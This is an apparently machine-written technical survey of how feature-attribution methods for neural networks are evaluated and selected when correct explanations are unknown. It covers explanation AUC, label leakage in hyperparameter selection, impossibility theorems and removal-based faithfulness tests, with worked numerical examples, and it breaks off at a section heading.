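# How feature-attribution methods are evaluated and selected when the correct explanation is unknown

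## What an attribution claims and what a missing label leaves unknown

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each part of the input mattered. These parts, or features, may be the pixels of a photograph, the words of a sentence, the bonds of a molecule or the activity levels of genes. People mostly want such scores for neural networks, because a network computes its output from a great many fitted numbers and nobody can read the reasons off them. A doctor might want to know which spot on a retinal scan led to a diagnosis, or a chemist which group of atoms made a network predict that a molecule is toxic. Researchers have proposed dozens of attribution methods, which often disagree. For most real tasks nobody has the correct explanation to check them against, so how to evaluate and choose among them has become a research question.

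Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a formal definition. Write the network as a function $F$ that turns $n$ input numbers into an output between 0 and 1. An attribution for the input $x$ is a list $(a_1, \ldots, a_n)$ in which $a_i$ is the contribution of $x_i$ to $F(x)$. As an invented example, suppose a classifier reads the review "the service was painfully slow" and puts the probability that it is negative at 0.90, against 0.50 for a blank sentence. An attribution might divide the difference of 0.40 like this:

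| Word | the | service | was | painfully | slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.20 |

These scores attribute half of the rise to "slow" and a quarter to "service". That is a claim about the classifier, and it can be false even if every reader of the review finds it plausible. Scores like these, which add up to the change in the prediction, have a property called completeness. Some methods lack it and give little more than a ranking of features.

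### The main families of methods

Most attribution methods are post-hoc: they explain a model that somebody has already trained, and they leave it unchanged.

Gradient methods measure how much the output would move if a feature moved slightly. The simplest multiply that gradient by the feature's value, and they fail wherever the function is flat. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output climbs from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and stays there. At $x=2$ the gradient is therefore zero, and $x$, the only feature there is, gets no credit for the climb. Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a neutral input $x'$, moves in a straight line to $x$ and adds up the gradients on the way:

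$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

These scores sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, and 20 to 300 steps along the line usually approximate the integral well enough.

Many image classifiers compute a coarse grid of values, with one cell per patch of the image, and average over the grid to get a score for each class. *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020) describes class activation mapping (CAM), which uses the class score of each cell before the averaging as a heatmap. These maps require almost no computation, but the coarse grid makes them blurry.

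Shapley-value methods borrow a rule from game theory for dividing the winnings of a team. Add the features to the input one at a time in some order, record how much the prediction changes when feature $i$ arrives, and average over all orders:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d!}\sum_{\pi}\left[v(\mathrm{Pre}_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\}) - v(\mathrm{Pre}_i^{\pi})\right]$$

Here $d$ is the number of features, $\mathrm{Pre}_i^{\pi}$ is the set of features that come before $i$ in the order $\pi$, and $v(S)$ is the prediction when only the features in $S$ are present. Computing the sum exactly takes $2^d$ evaluations of $v$. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes this as generally infeasible beyond 20 features, so practical versions such as SHAP approximate the sum, often by sampling.

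Learned masks are common for graph neural networks, whose inputs are nodes joined by edges, such as atoms joined by bonds. They are used to find a small part of the graph that preserves the model's prediction on its own. A graph with $M$ edges has $2^M$ candidate parts, so *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (Luo, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) gives each edge a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights until the masked graph yields nearly the original prediction, with a penalty on size. The older GNNExplainer repeats this optimisation for every graph. The paper's method, PGExplainer, trains a second network once to output edge weights for any graph. Both explainers need training, and someone must decide how long to train them.

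Inherently interpretable models need no separate explainer because they are trained to produce an explanation along with each prediction. Miao, Liu and Li (2022) propose one such graph model, GSAT, in *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism*. GSAT learns a probability of keeping each edge and drops edges at random accordingly. A penalty encourages more randomness, so only edges that help the prediction end up with probabilities near one, and users rank edges by those probabilities. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that a claim of inherent interpretability must be verified like any other. Attention weights were once considered inherently interpretable, but they lost much of that reputation when people tested them.

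### Two questions that share the word "correct"

Choe and colleagues point out that in photographs of ducks, water can be more strongly associated with the label "duck" than a duck's feet are. Suppose a classifier trained on such photographs has learned to detect water, and it labels a photograph of a duck on a pond. A heatmap should highlight the water if it is meant to show what the classifier relied on, but the bird if it is meant to show what makes "duck" the right label, so no single heatmap can correctly show both.

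Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reports what the model relies on. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of ground truth. The first is the set of features that determine the label in the process that generated the data. The second, which is the one relevant to faithfulness, is the set of features that influence the particular model, including spurious ones.

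The choice between the two depends on the use. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) shows this with two versions of Shapley values. The "interventional" version credits only features that the model uses. The "observational" version also credits features that correlate with them, so body mass index came out as important in a mortality model trained without it. For a model of loan defaults, Chen and colleagues set each applicant's top-ranked features to their average values. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking, which makes that ranking more useful to a rejected applicant who wants to lower the risk. In a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, the observational ranking recovered more of the 40, so it better suits a biologist who wants to find those genes rather than explain one fitted model.

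Plausibility, by contrast, is how well an explanation matches what people think is the right reason. In the duck example, the plausible explanation matches the correct answer about the data, because everyone knows what a duck looks like. In the gene simulation, nobody has an opinion about which 40 genes matter, although there is a definite answer about the data. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement can measure only plausibility, since people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. They worry about a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with a convincing explanation that is unrelated to how the model reached it.

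### Where explanation labels exist

An explanation label marks which features are the correct explanation, such as part of a molecule or a box around an object. Such labels are rare partly because of cost. Choe and colleagues note that boxes and outlines are far more expensive to collect than the name of the object. The deeper reason is that an annotator looking at a photo of a pond can't tell whether the network used the water to make its prediction. One could try to find out by deleting the water and checking whether the prediction changes. Removal tests do roughly this by deleting or keeping the features an explanation ranks highest. But as Miró-Nicolau and colleagues observe, deleting part of a natural input means putting something in its place, and the result may be unlike anything the model was trained on.

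Labels exist where researchers built the data. For the dataset BA-2Motifs, Luo and colleagues generated random graphs and attached either a house-shaped motif or a ring of five nodes to each. The motif determines the class, so its edges are the labels. The labels are less clear-cut for Mutag, a set of 4,337 real molecules sorted by whether they cause mutations. Earlier chemistry had tied mutagenic effects to carbon rings carrying NH₂ or NO₂ groups. Luo and colleagues saw that the rings occur in both classes, so they counted only the two groups as the explanation. The Mutag label therefore combines chemical knowledge with a judgement about what separates the classes, and nobody inspected a network to make it. For photographs, the boxes and outlines in object-detection datasets serve as labels.

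Many of the datasets people care about have no explanation labels. Miao and colleagues used six molecular-property datasets, including one on HIV, and one dataset of film-review sentences. Without labels for any of these, they could report only prediction performance and, for the sentences, pictures of the explanations.

Jacovi and Goldberg would keep human-provided labels out of faithfulness tests. That seems too strict for data with planted features, but their objection shows that a label-based score assumes the trained model uses the labelled features. A dataset's design can make this assumption safer. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) describes a dataset of geometric shapes on busy backgrounds that carry no information about the class, so a classifier has little besides the shapes to use. On natural images, a low score could mean that the explainer failed or that the model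 relied on something else in the image, such as water in the background. Sundararajan and colleagues could find no empirical test that distinguished these two cases, so they relied on axioms instead.

### Computing explanation AUC by hand

The usual score against labels is explanation AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the probability that a randomly chosen labelled-important feature has a higher score than a randomly chosen unimportant one. Ties earn half credit, as in the standard formula that *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) gives for AUC in general:

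$$\mathrm{AUC} = P(s^+ > s^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s^+ = s^-)$$

where $s^+$ is the score of an important feature and $s^-$ that of an unimportant one.

If an annotator marks "painfully" and "slow" as the reasons the earlier review is negative, the two important words and three unimportant ones form six important-unimportant pairs. "Slow", at 0.20, ranks above "the", "service" and "was", so three pairs are in the right order. "Painfully", at 0.07, ranks above "the" and "was" but below "service", at 0.10, so two more are right. The explanation AUC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. If "painfully" had tied with "service", that pair would have counted as half, giving 5.5/6, or about 0.92. A perfect ranking gets 1, and scores unrelated to the labels get 0.5 on average.

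Only the order counts, so doubling the score of "slow" changes nothing. The calculation also doesn't use the classifier. The classifier may react more to "service" than to "painfully", perhaps because people who write about service are usually complaining. In that case, an attribution that ranks "service" higher is faithful, but the calculation still counts that pair against it. In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) object to fixed labels because they stay the same whichever model is being explained.

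### Choosing settings without a guide

Every explainer requires choices. Integrated gradients needs no training, but someone must choose the neutral input $x'$. Sarpong and Commey give the example of $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2$ at the point $(1,1)$. Starting from $(0,0)$, each feature scores ½, but starting from $(1,0)$, the scores are 0 and 1. Both results are correct because they measure the change in $f$ from different starting points. If $x'$ is a black image, a black pixel always scores zero because the factor $x_i - x'_i$ vanishes, even when the pixel is part of the object being classified, such as a black cat.

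Sundararajan and colleagues call $x'$ the "baseline". Luo and colleagues, like most machine learning researchers, use "baseline" for an existing method that they compare with a new one. Both meanings often appear in the same paper, so it is safer to call $x'$ the reference input and the existing method a baseline method.

Hyperparameters are settings that training does not fit, such as the penalty on the size of a mask. A checkpoint is the state of a model saved at one point in training. The seed is the number that fixes the random choices in training a model or computing an explanation, so changing only the seed can change the result. A method's search budget is the set of hyperparameter settings, seeds and checkpoints that researchers may try before reporting its result.

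For ordinary prediction, researchers routinely fit versions of a model on training data, compare them on separate validation data, and use the test data only once, for the final report. The comparison needs a selection criterion, the quantity used to choose among versions. Prediction accuracy works well because the validation data include the correct predictions.

Deciding when to stop training an explainer would require the right explanations. Miao and colleagues found this on Mutag with PGExplainer and another mask method, GraphMask. Both methods produced good explanations in the first five to ten passes through the data, while their training loss, the quantity being minimised, was still high. Further training lowered the loss but made the explanations substantially worse. Without explanation labels, someone watching the loss would have kept training instead of stopping early. Miao and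 colleagues remark that practical tasks seldom come with labels that could settle when to stop.

Label-based selection means choosing a setting, checkpoint or model by its agreement with explanation labels on validation data. Label-free selection uses a criterion that doesn't require those labels. One of Miao and colleagues' choices was label-free. For each of ten seeds, they applied the post-hoc methods to an independently trained model with the best predictive performance on validation data, rather than searching for the model that gave the best explanations. A chemist without explanation labels can follow that rule but not a label-based one, so an explanation AUC that depends on label-based selection describes what people with labels would get, even if it is computed on fresh test data. Picking the highest of many noisy validation scores adds a separate bias.

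## Why choosing the best validation explanation misstates performance: the theory

Suppose a team trains a graph explainer ten times, changing only the random seed, scores each version on labelled validation molecules, and publishes the highest explanation AUC, 0.91. A chemist who trains the same method on unlabelled molecules should expect a lower AUC.

Part of the shortfall is due to luck. A validation set holds a limited number of molecules, so each score reflects both quality and luck, and the version with the highest score was probably lucky. We call this error score reuse, because the team reports the same scores it used to choose the version. The team can correct it by scoring the chosen version again on molecules that played no part in the choice.

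The rest of the shortfall arises because the winning version was chosen using labels, which the chemist can't do. We call this error "borrowed labels". If the winning version scores 0.89 on fresh test molecules, a larger test set would only make that estimate more precise. The chemist would still have ten versions and no way to tell which is the good one.

Unequal search also distorts comparisons between methods. If a team tries ten versions of its own method but runs a rival once with default settings, part of the gap between them is due to the extra search. The team can remove that part only by giving both methods the same search budget, because it remains even on fresh test data.

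Borrowed labels are easy to miss because researchers already take the usual precaution of keeping a clean test set. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, treat the general problem as information leakage, in which people developing a model receive information that should be available only at deployment. They count it as leakage even when researchers look at deployment data and pick settings by eye. They argue that anyone who proposes an algorithm for new conditions must also specify how to select its hyperparameters. Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues (2024), in *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, apply the same objection to methods that locate objects with heatmaps. These methods learn from class labels alone, but researchers use hand-drawn boxes to choose among the trained models, which overstates the accuracy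 that users without boxes will get.

### How much the best of several tries gains

The size of all three errors follows from a short calculation. Let the true quality of a method's versions follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. For $n$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the probability that all of them lie below $x$ is $\Phi(x)^n$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function. Differentiating gives the density of the largest draw, and its average is

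$$c_n = n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\varphi(x)\,dx$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal density. Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives the general integral for any rank. A table from the University of Washington lists $c_5 = 1.16$ and $c_{10} = 1.54$, and evaluating the integral for 30 draws gives $c_{30} = 2.04$. Someone who could see the true quality of $n$ versions and took the best would therefore get $\mu + c_n\sigma$ on average. The gain grows slowly: going from ten tries to thirty adds only half a standard deviation.

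Most selection criteria track quality imperfectly. Let $r$ be the correlation between the criterion and true quality across versions, and write the quality of a version as

$$Q = \mu + \sigma\left(rZ + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\varepsilon\right)$$

where $Z$ is the criterion, rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and $\varepsilon$ is everything about quality that the criterion misses. Choosing the version with the highest $Z$ gives an average $Z$ of $c_n$. The choice has no effect on $\varepsilon$, which still averages zero. So

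$$E[Q_{\text{chosen}}] = \mu + r\,c_n\,\sigma$$

To estimate the error from score reuse, suppose the validation score is true quality plus noise with standard deviation $\tau$. Then $r = \sigma/\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}$, and the winning score averages $\mu + c_n\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}$. On average, it exceeds the winner's true quality by $c_n\tau^2/\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}$. If ten versions are equally good and the noise has a standard deviation of 3 points, the published maximum is about 4.6 points too high on average. A larger validation set reduces both $\tau$ and this error.

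With borrowed labels, the overstatement is $(r_L - r_U)\,c_n\,\sigma$, where $r_L$ is the correlation of the team's criterion with quality and $r_U$ is that of the user's label-free criterion. The overstatement does not depend on the amount of test data.

If two identical methods get 30 tries and 5 tries, and both teams choose with perfect labels, the method with 30 tries comes out $0.88\sigma$ ahead because its team searched more.

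The outcome then depends on how large $r$ is for someone without explanation labels, who will often choose by prediction accuracy. A survey of methods for tissue images, *Deep Weakly-Supervised Learning Methods for Classification and Localization in Histology Images* (2019), warns that hyperparameters tuned for classification need not be the best for finding the cancerous region. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports that models with equivalent predictions can give different attributions, particularly when one is a tree model and the other is linear. Each attribution may be faithful to its own model, but a user who wants to know which features matter in the data can't use accuracy to choose between equally accurate models. The correlation can even be negative. Miao and colleagues saw explanations on Mutag get worse as training loss fell.

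### A ranking that reverses

The formula shows that borrowed labels raise some methods' scores more than others, because the gain is proportional to $\sigma$. This matters more than an equal gain would. For example, method A's versions might average 75 points with a standard deviation of 2, while method B's average 68 with a standard deviation of 10, and each method gets ten tries.

| Correlation of criterion with quality | Method A | Method B |
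|---|---|---|
| 1 (perfect labels) | 78.1 | 83.4 |
| 0.57 | 76.8 | 76.8 |
| 0.3 | 75.9 | 72.6 |
| 0 (uninformative) | 75.0 | 68.0 |

With perfect labels B wins by more than 5 points, and with an uninformative criterion A wins by 7. So a laboratory with plenty of labels should pick B, while the chemist should pick A unless some label-free criterion correlates with quality at more than about 0.57. Giving A and B equal search budgets doesn't prevent this reversal, and with perfect labels B needs only four tries to overtake A.

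These figures assume independent, normally distributed qualities and a criterion that is equally informative everywhere. Real scores break these assumptions in ways that can matter a good deal:

- Scores have a ceiling. For a method that averages 95 out of 100 with a standard deviation of 4, the formula puts the best of thirty tries at 103.
- Quality is often skewed. A method that scores 80 in nine runs out of ten and collapses to 30 in the other has a mean of 75 and a standard deviation of 15. The formula gives 98 for the best of ten, but no run ever exceeds 80. A method with rare excellent runs errs in the other direction once the search is long enough to find one.
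- Checkpoints from one training run resemble each other. If every pair has correlation $\rho$ in quality, the gain shrinks to $c_n\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$. Ten checkpoints with $\rho = 0.9$ gain $0.49\sigma$, which is less than the best of two independent runs ($0.56\sigma$).

The value of $r$ can also differ between methods, or between the bad versions and the good ones. For example, a criterion that reliably identifies collapsed runs may be useless for ranking the rest. The formula can therefore show the direction of an error and roughly how large it can get, but it is better to use the scores of all the runs when they are available.

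### Overfitting the selection criterion

Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, found that more search can hurt, although in the formula it never does as long as $r$ is positive. They studied ordinary classifiers, for which the correct answers are available. They drew 1,000 datasets of 64 points each from a known distribution. On each dataset, they tuned a classifier's hyperparameters step by step to lower its cross-validation error, which is the error on parts of the data held out in turn. Because they knew the distribution, they could also compute the true error. On average, the true error fell for the first 30 to 40 steps and then began to rise while the cross-validation error kept falling, because the later steps fitted the hyperparameters to peculiarities of the 64 points.

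This happens because the criterion is an estimate from finite data, and its error has two parts. Bias is how far the estimate is off on average, and variance is how much it changes from one sample to the next. If the estimate is five points too low for every setting, the right setting still scores highest, but if it is correct on average and varies a lot between samples, almost any setting may score highest. Cawley and Talbot conclude that low variance matters at least as much as lack of bias.

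They then compared a simple and a flexible version of one classifier on 13 benchmark datasets. The simple version used a single scale for all input features. The flexible version used a separate scale for each, so in principle it could always have matched the simple one. After tuning, the flexible version was significantly better on only one dataset and significantly worse on most. On a heart-disease dataset, it scored better on the selection criterion but had a test error of 22.8%, against 16.7% for the simple version. The same could well happen to an explainer with many hyperparameters and a few dozen labelled validation molecules.

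Evaluation protocols can hide this damage. One protocol popular at the time tuned the hyperparameters on five of a dataset's random splits (usually 100) and used the median values on every split. Compared with tuning afresh on each split, this lowered the reported error on the heart data by 1.0 point for kernel ridge regression but only 0.3 for a Gaussian process classifier. When Cawley and Talbot tuned three classifiers afresh on each split, the classifiers' average ranks were almost equal. When they used the median protocol for kernel ridge regression alone, it ranked significantly better than the other two, a difference they call "entirely spurious".

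The median protocol still gave results that were too good when Cawley and Talbot repeated the comparison on simulated data with no overlap between the tuning and test data, so overlap alone does not explain the bias. The median of five tuned settings is less noisy than the single setting that a user with one dataset would get. This is a mild case of borrowed labels, in which the test data are kept separate but the choice rests on more information than the user has. The protocol also biases comparisons towards methods with the noisiest selection criteria, which gain most from the median.

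Their remedy is to treat selection as part of the method by rerunning it in every trial and reporting the performance of the learning algorithm and selection procedure together. Users of their classifiers could follow that procedure because they had labels for their training data. For explanations, the procedure also has to work without explanation labels.

### Why class labels cannot always locate the duck

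Choe and colleagues proved a lemma showing that an important class of methods cannot recover the missing labels from the ones a user has. They divide images into patches and suppose that each patch shows one recognisable cue, such as a duck's head, a duck's feet, sky or water. The user knows only whether a photograph contains a duck ($Y=1$) and wants to know which patches belong to the duck. To favour the method as much as possible, they assume it has the exact probability of a duck given each cue, $p(Y=1 \mid M)$, and uses that probability as the patch's score. Class activation maps approximate this score.

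By the lemma, some threshold on the scores separates the object from the background perfectly if and only if

$$\frac{p(Y=1\mid M^{\text{fg}})}{p(Y=1\mid M^{\text{bg}})} \ge 1$$

for every foreground cue $M^{\text{fg}}$ and background cue $M^{\text{bg}}$, leaving aside cases of probability zero. The proof is short. If every foreground cue scores at least as high as every background cue, a threshold fits between the two groups. If a threshold does separate them, each foreground cue must score above it and each background cue below, so the ratio can't fall under 1.

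The condition fails in a made-up example with 1,000 patches from photographs of ducks and 1,000 from other photographs. Water fills 400 of the patches from duck photographs and 100 of the others, so a water patch comes from a duck photograph with probability 0.8. Feet fill 20 patches in each group, since hens and gulls also have feet, so the probability for a foot patch is 0.5. Any threshold low enough to accept the feet also accepts the water. The heatmap is therefore wrong about where the duck is, even though the classifier has learned its task perfectly.

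Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, the journal version, break the ratio down with Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{p(\text{duck}\mid\text{feet})}{p(\text{duck}\mid\text{water})} = \frac{p(\text{feet}\mid\text{duck})}{p(\text{water}\mid\text{duck})}\cdot\left(\frac{p(\text{feet})}{p(\text{water})}\right)^{-1}$$

They explain the failure by the fact that duck photographs contain far more water than feet, which doesn't fully explain it. The ranking depends on how common each cue is in duck photographs relative to all photographs. If feet appeared only in duck photographs, a foot would imply a duck with certainty, and no amount of water could outrank it. Their two proposed remedies do follow from the formula. They suggest collecting more duck photographs with visible feet, or adding photographs of ponds without ducks. In the example, the second remedy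 works if it raises the count of water patches outside duck photographs from 100 to 500, which lowers the probability for water to 0.44 and puts feet ahead.

The lemma covers methods that score each patch by its association with the class. A method with outside knowledge, such as that animals are compact and ponds are not, could do better. Without such knowledge, tuning against boxes provides information that the class labels lack. Choe and colleagues describe heavy hyperparameter search as a hidden form of supervision, and mention one group that set a threshold after "observing a few qualitative results".

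Choe and colleagues conclude that some location labels are unavoidable. Their protocol gives every method the same small set of boxed images and, where good settings aren't already known, 30 random hyperparameter settings. Researchers may use the test set only for the final report. These rules prevent unequal search and most reuse of test scores, although the box metric still picks the best heatmap threshold on the test images. Murtaza and colleagues object that the protocol still relies on location labels. Ten boxed images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes make 10,000 images, and anyone who had them could train on them directly. Murtaza and colleagues instead choose models using pseudo-boxes, which are rough boxes that off-the-shelf software draws without human help. In their experiments, this worked about as well as choosing with hand-drawn boxes. The lemma doesn't rule this out, because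 the software brings in outside knowledge of what objects look like.

### What complete and linear attributions cannot guarantee

A user without labels might choose a method for its mathematical properties instead of its evaluation scores, as Sundararajan and colleagues recommended when they derived integrated gradients from axioms. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2024) examines how much two of those properties guarantee. Completeness means that the attributions add up to the change in the prediction, and linearity means that the attribution for a sum of models equals the sum of their attributions. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both.

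The theorems concern a user who sees the scores for one input and must answer a yes-or-no question about the model, such as whether raising a feature slightly would raise the prediction. They assume that the class of possible models is moderately rich, a condition neural networks easily meet. For some such questions, no rule for reading the scores can guarantee a sensitivity and specificity that add up to more than 1, the total for a coin toss.

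A model with one feature shows why. Suppose it outputs 0.2 at the reference input, 0, and 0.6 at the actual input, 1. Completeness alone forces the feature's score to be 0.4, the difference between the outputs. One model might rise steadily between these points and keep rising. Another might reach 0.9 when the feature is 0.8, fall to 0.6 when it is 1, and keep falling. A rejected loan applicant who wants a higher output should raise the feature under the first model and lower it under the second, but the score is 0.4 for both. Linearity extends the argument to models that add up one-feature functions. A rich model class always contains models whose outputs vary away from the input in the way needed to produce the same scores.

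This worst-case result proves that misleading models exist in the class, but it doesn't establish how often training produces one. Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on trained networks, where the methods often performed near chance, so the problem isn't confined to constructed cases. Despite the theorems, scores are informative about linear models, whose slope is constant, and a gradient correctly describes a model's behaviour in a small enough neighbourhood of the input.

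Later work has mostly asked what extra assumptions would help. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) calls an explanation informative if, among all models that make the observed prediction, those that would also give the observed explanation form a less complex set. Complexity is measured by how well a set's members can fit random noise. Gradients fail this test for differentiable functions in general, because a function with a given gradient at one point can behave arbitrarily elsewhere. SHAP fails it for decision trees. Gradient explanations pass if the function is restricted to low gradients and curvature, and SHAP passes if the trees are shallow. Alternatively, the provider can attest that an explanation holds throughout a region around the input. A developer could disclose such facts without any explanation labels.

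Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, think the axioms are too restrictive. They consider methods that are complete and linear, that give zero to any feature the model doesn't use, and whose scores change only slightly when the model changes slightly. For a smooth model, the scores from any such method differ from the gradient times the distance from the reference input by at most $L_x d M/2$, where $M$ is the model's greatest curvature, $d$ the number of features, and $L_x$ a measure of how strongly the scores react to changes in the model. The choice among these methods therefore hardly matters for a nearly linear model with few features. With strong curvature or thousands of pixels, the bound allows large disagreements, and the axioms provide no basis for choosing one method over another. Taimeskhanov and Garreau keep only linearity and build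 attributions from very simple functions.

*Prospector Heads* (2024) presents a method that its designers made neither complete nor linear because of the theorems. This proof therefore doesn't apply to the method, but showing that the method is accurate requires separate evidence.

Dropping these axioms doesn't remove every obstacle. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when features are collinear, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once, where complete means that it puts every pair of features in order. If two genes always rise and fall together, one accurate model may rely on the first and an equally accurate one on the second. The ranking must then change between the models, misreport one of them, or declare a tie. Averaging over many models makes the ranking stable but gives up the strict order.

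Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then querying the model directly. The loan applicant can have the lender raise the feature a little, rerun the model and see which way the output moves. This takes many evaluations when the question involves many features or a wide range of changes, but it needs no explanation labels. They find that it can outperform more elaborate attribution methods.

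## Tests that need no labels: removing features, retraining and randomising

A lender who changes one feature and reruns the model is checking an explanation without knowing the correct one. Most label-free tests are removal tests, which do the same on a larger scale.

### Removal tests for images, text and graphs

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) defined the two versions now common for images. The deletion test removes pixels from most to least important and plots the probability of the predicted class against the fraction removed. A good ranking makes the curve fall early, so a smaller area under it is better. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred canvas and adds pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better. Petsiuk and colleagues wanted a test that would not penalise an explanation of "car" for highlighting the road if the classifier used the road.

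The review "the service was painfully slow" from the first section can serve as a worked example. The attribution there ranked the words slow, service, painfully, was, the. Suppose the classifier gives these probabilities of a negative review as the words disappear:

| Order of removal | 0 removed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| slow, service, painfully, was, the | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
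| slow, painfully, service, was, the | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| the, was, service, painfully, slow | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

Each step removes a fifth of the words. Joining the points with straight lines gives an area for the first row of

$$\frac{1}{5}\left(\frac{0.90}{2} + 0.72 + 0.66 + 0.52 + 0.51 + \frac{0.50}{2}\right) = 0.622$$

The second row has an area of 0.602 and the third 0.802. The test therefore shows, without an annotator labelling the important words, that the attribution's order is far better than its near-reverse but would improve if "service" and "painfully" were swapped.

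For text, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, use two differences instead of a curve. Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability that the model gives its predicted class $j$, and let $r$ be the words an explanation selects. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x\setminus r)_j, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in class probability after deleting the selected words, and it should be high. Sufficiency is the drop after deleting everything else, and it should be low. In the table, if $r$ is "painfully slow", deleting it leaves "the service was" and lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.56, so comprehensiveness is 0.34. "Painfully slow" on its own gets 0.83, so sufficiency is 0.07. An explanation can do well on sufficiency but badly on comprehensiveness. If a review complains twice about slowness and the explanation selects one complaint,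 that complaint may be enough for the prediction, but deleting it changes little because the other is still there. Both measures also work for a language model that writes text, using the log-probability of its answer instead of the class probability.

Graph researchers usually count correct predictions instead of measuring probabilities. In the notation of Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, slightly simplified, the scores over $N$ graphs are

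$$\mathrm{Fid}^+ = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left[\mathbb{1}(f(x_i)=y_i) - \mathbb{1}(f(x_i\setminus r_i)=y_i)\right]$$

$$\mathrm{Fid}^- = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left[\mathbb{1}(f(x_i)=y_i) - \mathbb{1}(f(r_i)=y_i)\right]$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If a network classifies 90 of 100 molecules correctly, 40 after losing the highlighted bonds and 85 with only those bonds, fidelity-plus is 0.50 and fidelity-minus is 0.05. High fidelity-plus and low fidelity-minus are good. Both depend on how many bonds the explanation may contain, since an explanation that includes the whole molecule gets a perfect fidelity-minus. Fidelity-minus is also close to the quantity that mask explainers such as GNNExplainer minimise in training, which gives them an advantage over methods that never optimised it.

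### Infidelity: predicting the size of the change

Deletion curves use only the order of the scores. The infidelity measure of *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) also uses their sizes. Draw a random perturbation $I$, subtract it from the input, and compare the real change in the output with the change that the attribution $a$ implies:

$$\mathrm{INFD}(a) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\left[\left(I^{\top}a - \left(F(x) - F(x - I)\right)\right)^2\right]$$

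When the perturbation deletes whole words, $I^{\top}a$ is the sum of the deleted words' scores. "Slow" and "service" have scores of 0.20 and 0.10, which implies a drop of 0.30. The actual drop in the table is 0.24, so the squared error is 0.0036. For "slow" and "painfully", the implied drop is 0.27 and the actual drop is 0.34, so the squared error is 0.0049. Infidelity is the average of these squared errors, and lower is better.

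The result depends on how one draws $I$. The paper shows that many existing explanations minimise infidelity, each for its own kind of perturbation. Rawal and colleagues use this to object to the whole family of scores. With squared error and random Gaussian noise around the input, the best-scoring explanation is LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on perturbed copies of the input. As the noise shrinks, the best-scoring explanation becomes the gradient. If the perturbations swap features for their average values, with suitable weights, it is SHAP. The choice of perturbation therefore largely decides whether such a score favours LIME or SHAP. The score can still be useful to someone with a particular change in mind, such as a loan applicant who can alter income but not age.

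### What happens to a damaged input

All these tests run the model on inputs with features removed, so the prediction may collapse because the input looks strange rather than because the missing features mattered. The values that replace those features can also add evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues noticed that an oval region pasted onto a plain canvas may look like a balloon to the classifier, so they inserted pixels into a blurred copy of the photograph instead. For deletion they replaced pixels with a constant colour, because a good classifier can infer what a small blurred patch contains from its surroundings.

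These choices affect which methods score well. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharp maps do better under deletion, while insertion favours spread-out maps, which add useful secondary detail sooner. It recommends deletion because the early steps stay close to the real photograph, whereas insertion starts far from it.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much of the drop in accuracy occurs because the damaged photographs are unlike those the network was trained on. Their network classified 76.68% of ImageNet photographs correctly, but only 0.5% after they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the mean colour. A network trained from scratch on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to name the object was evidently still in the damaged photographs,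 and the original network could not use it because it had never seen such pictures.

### Remove and retrain

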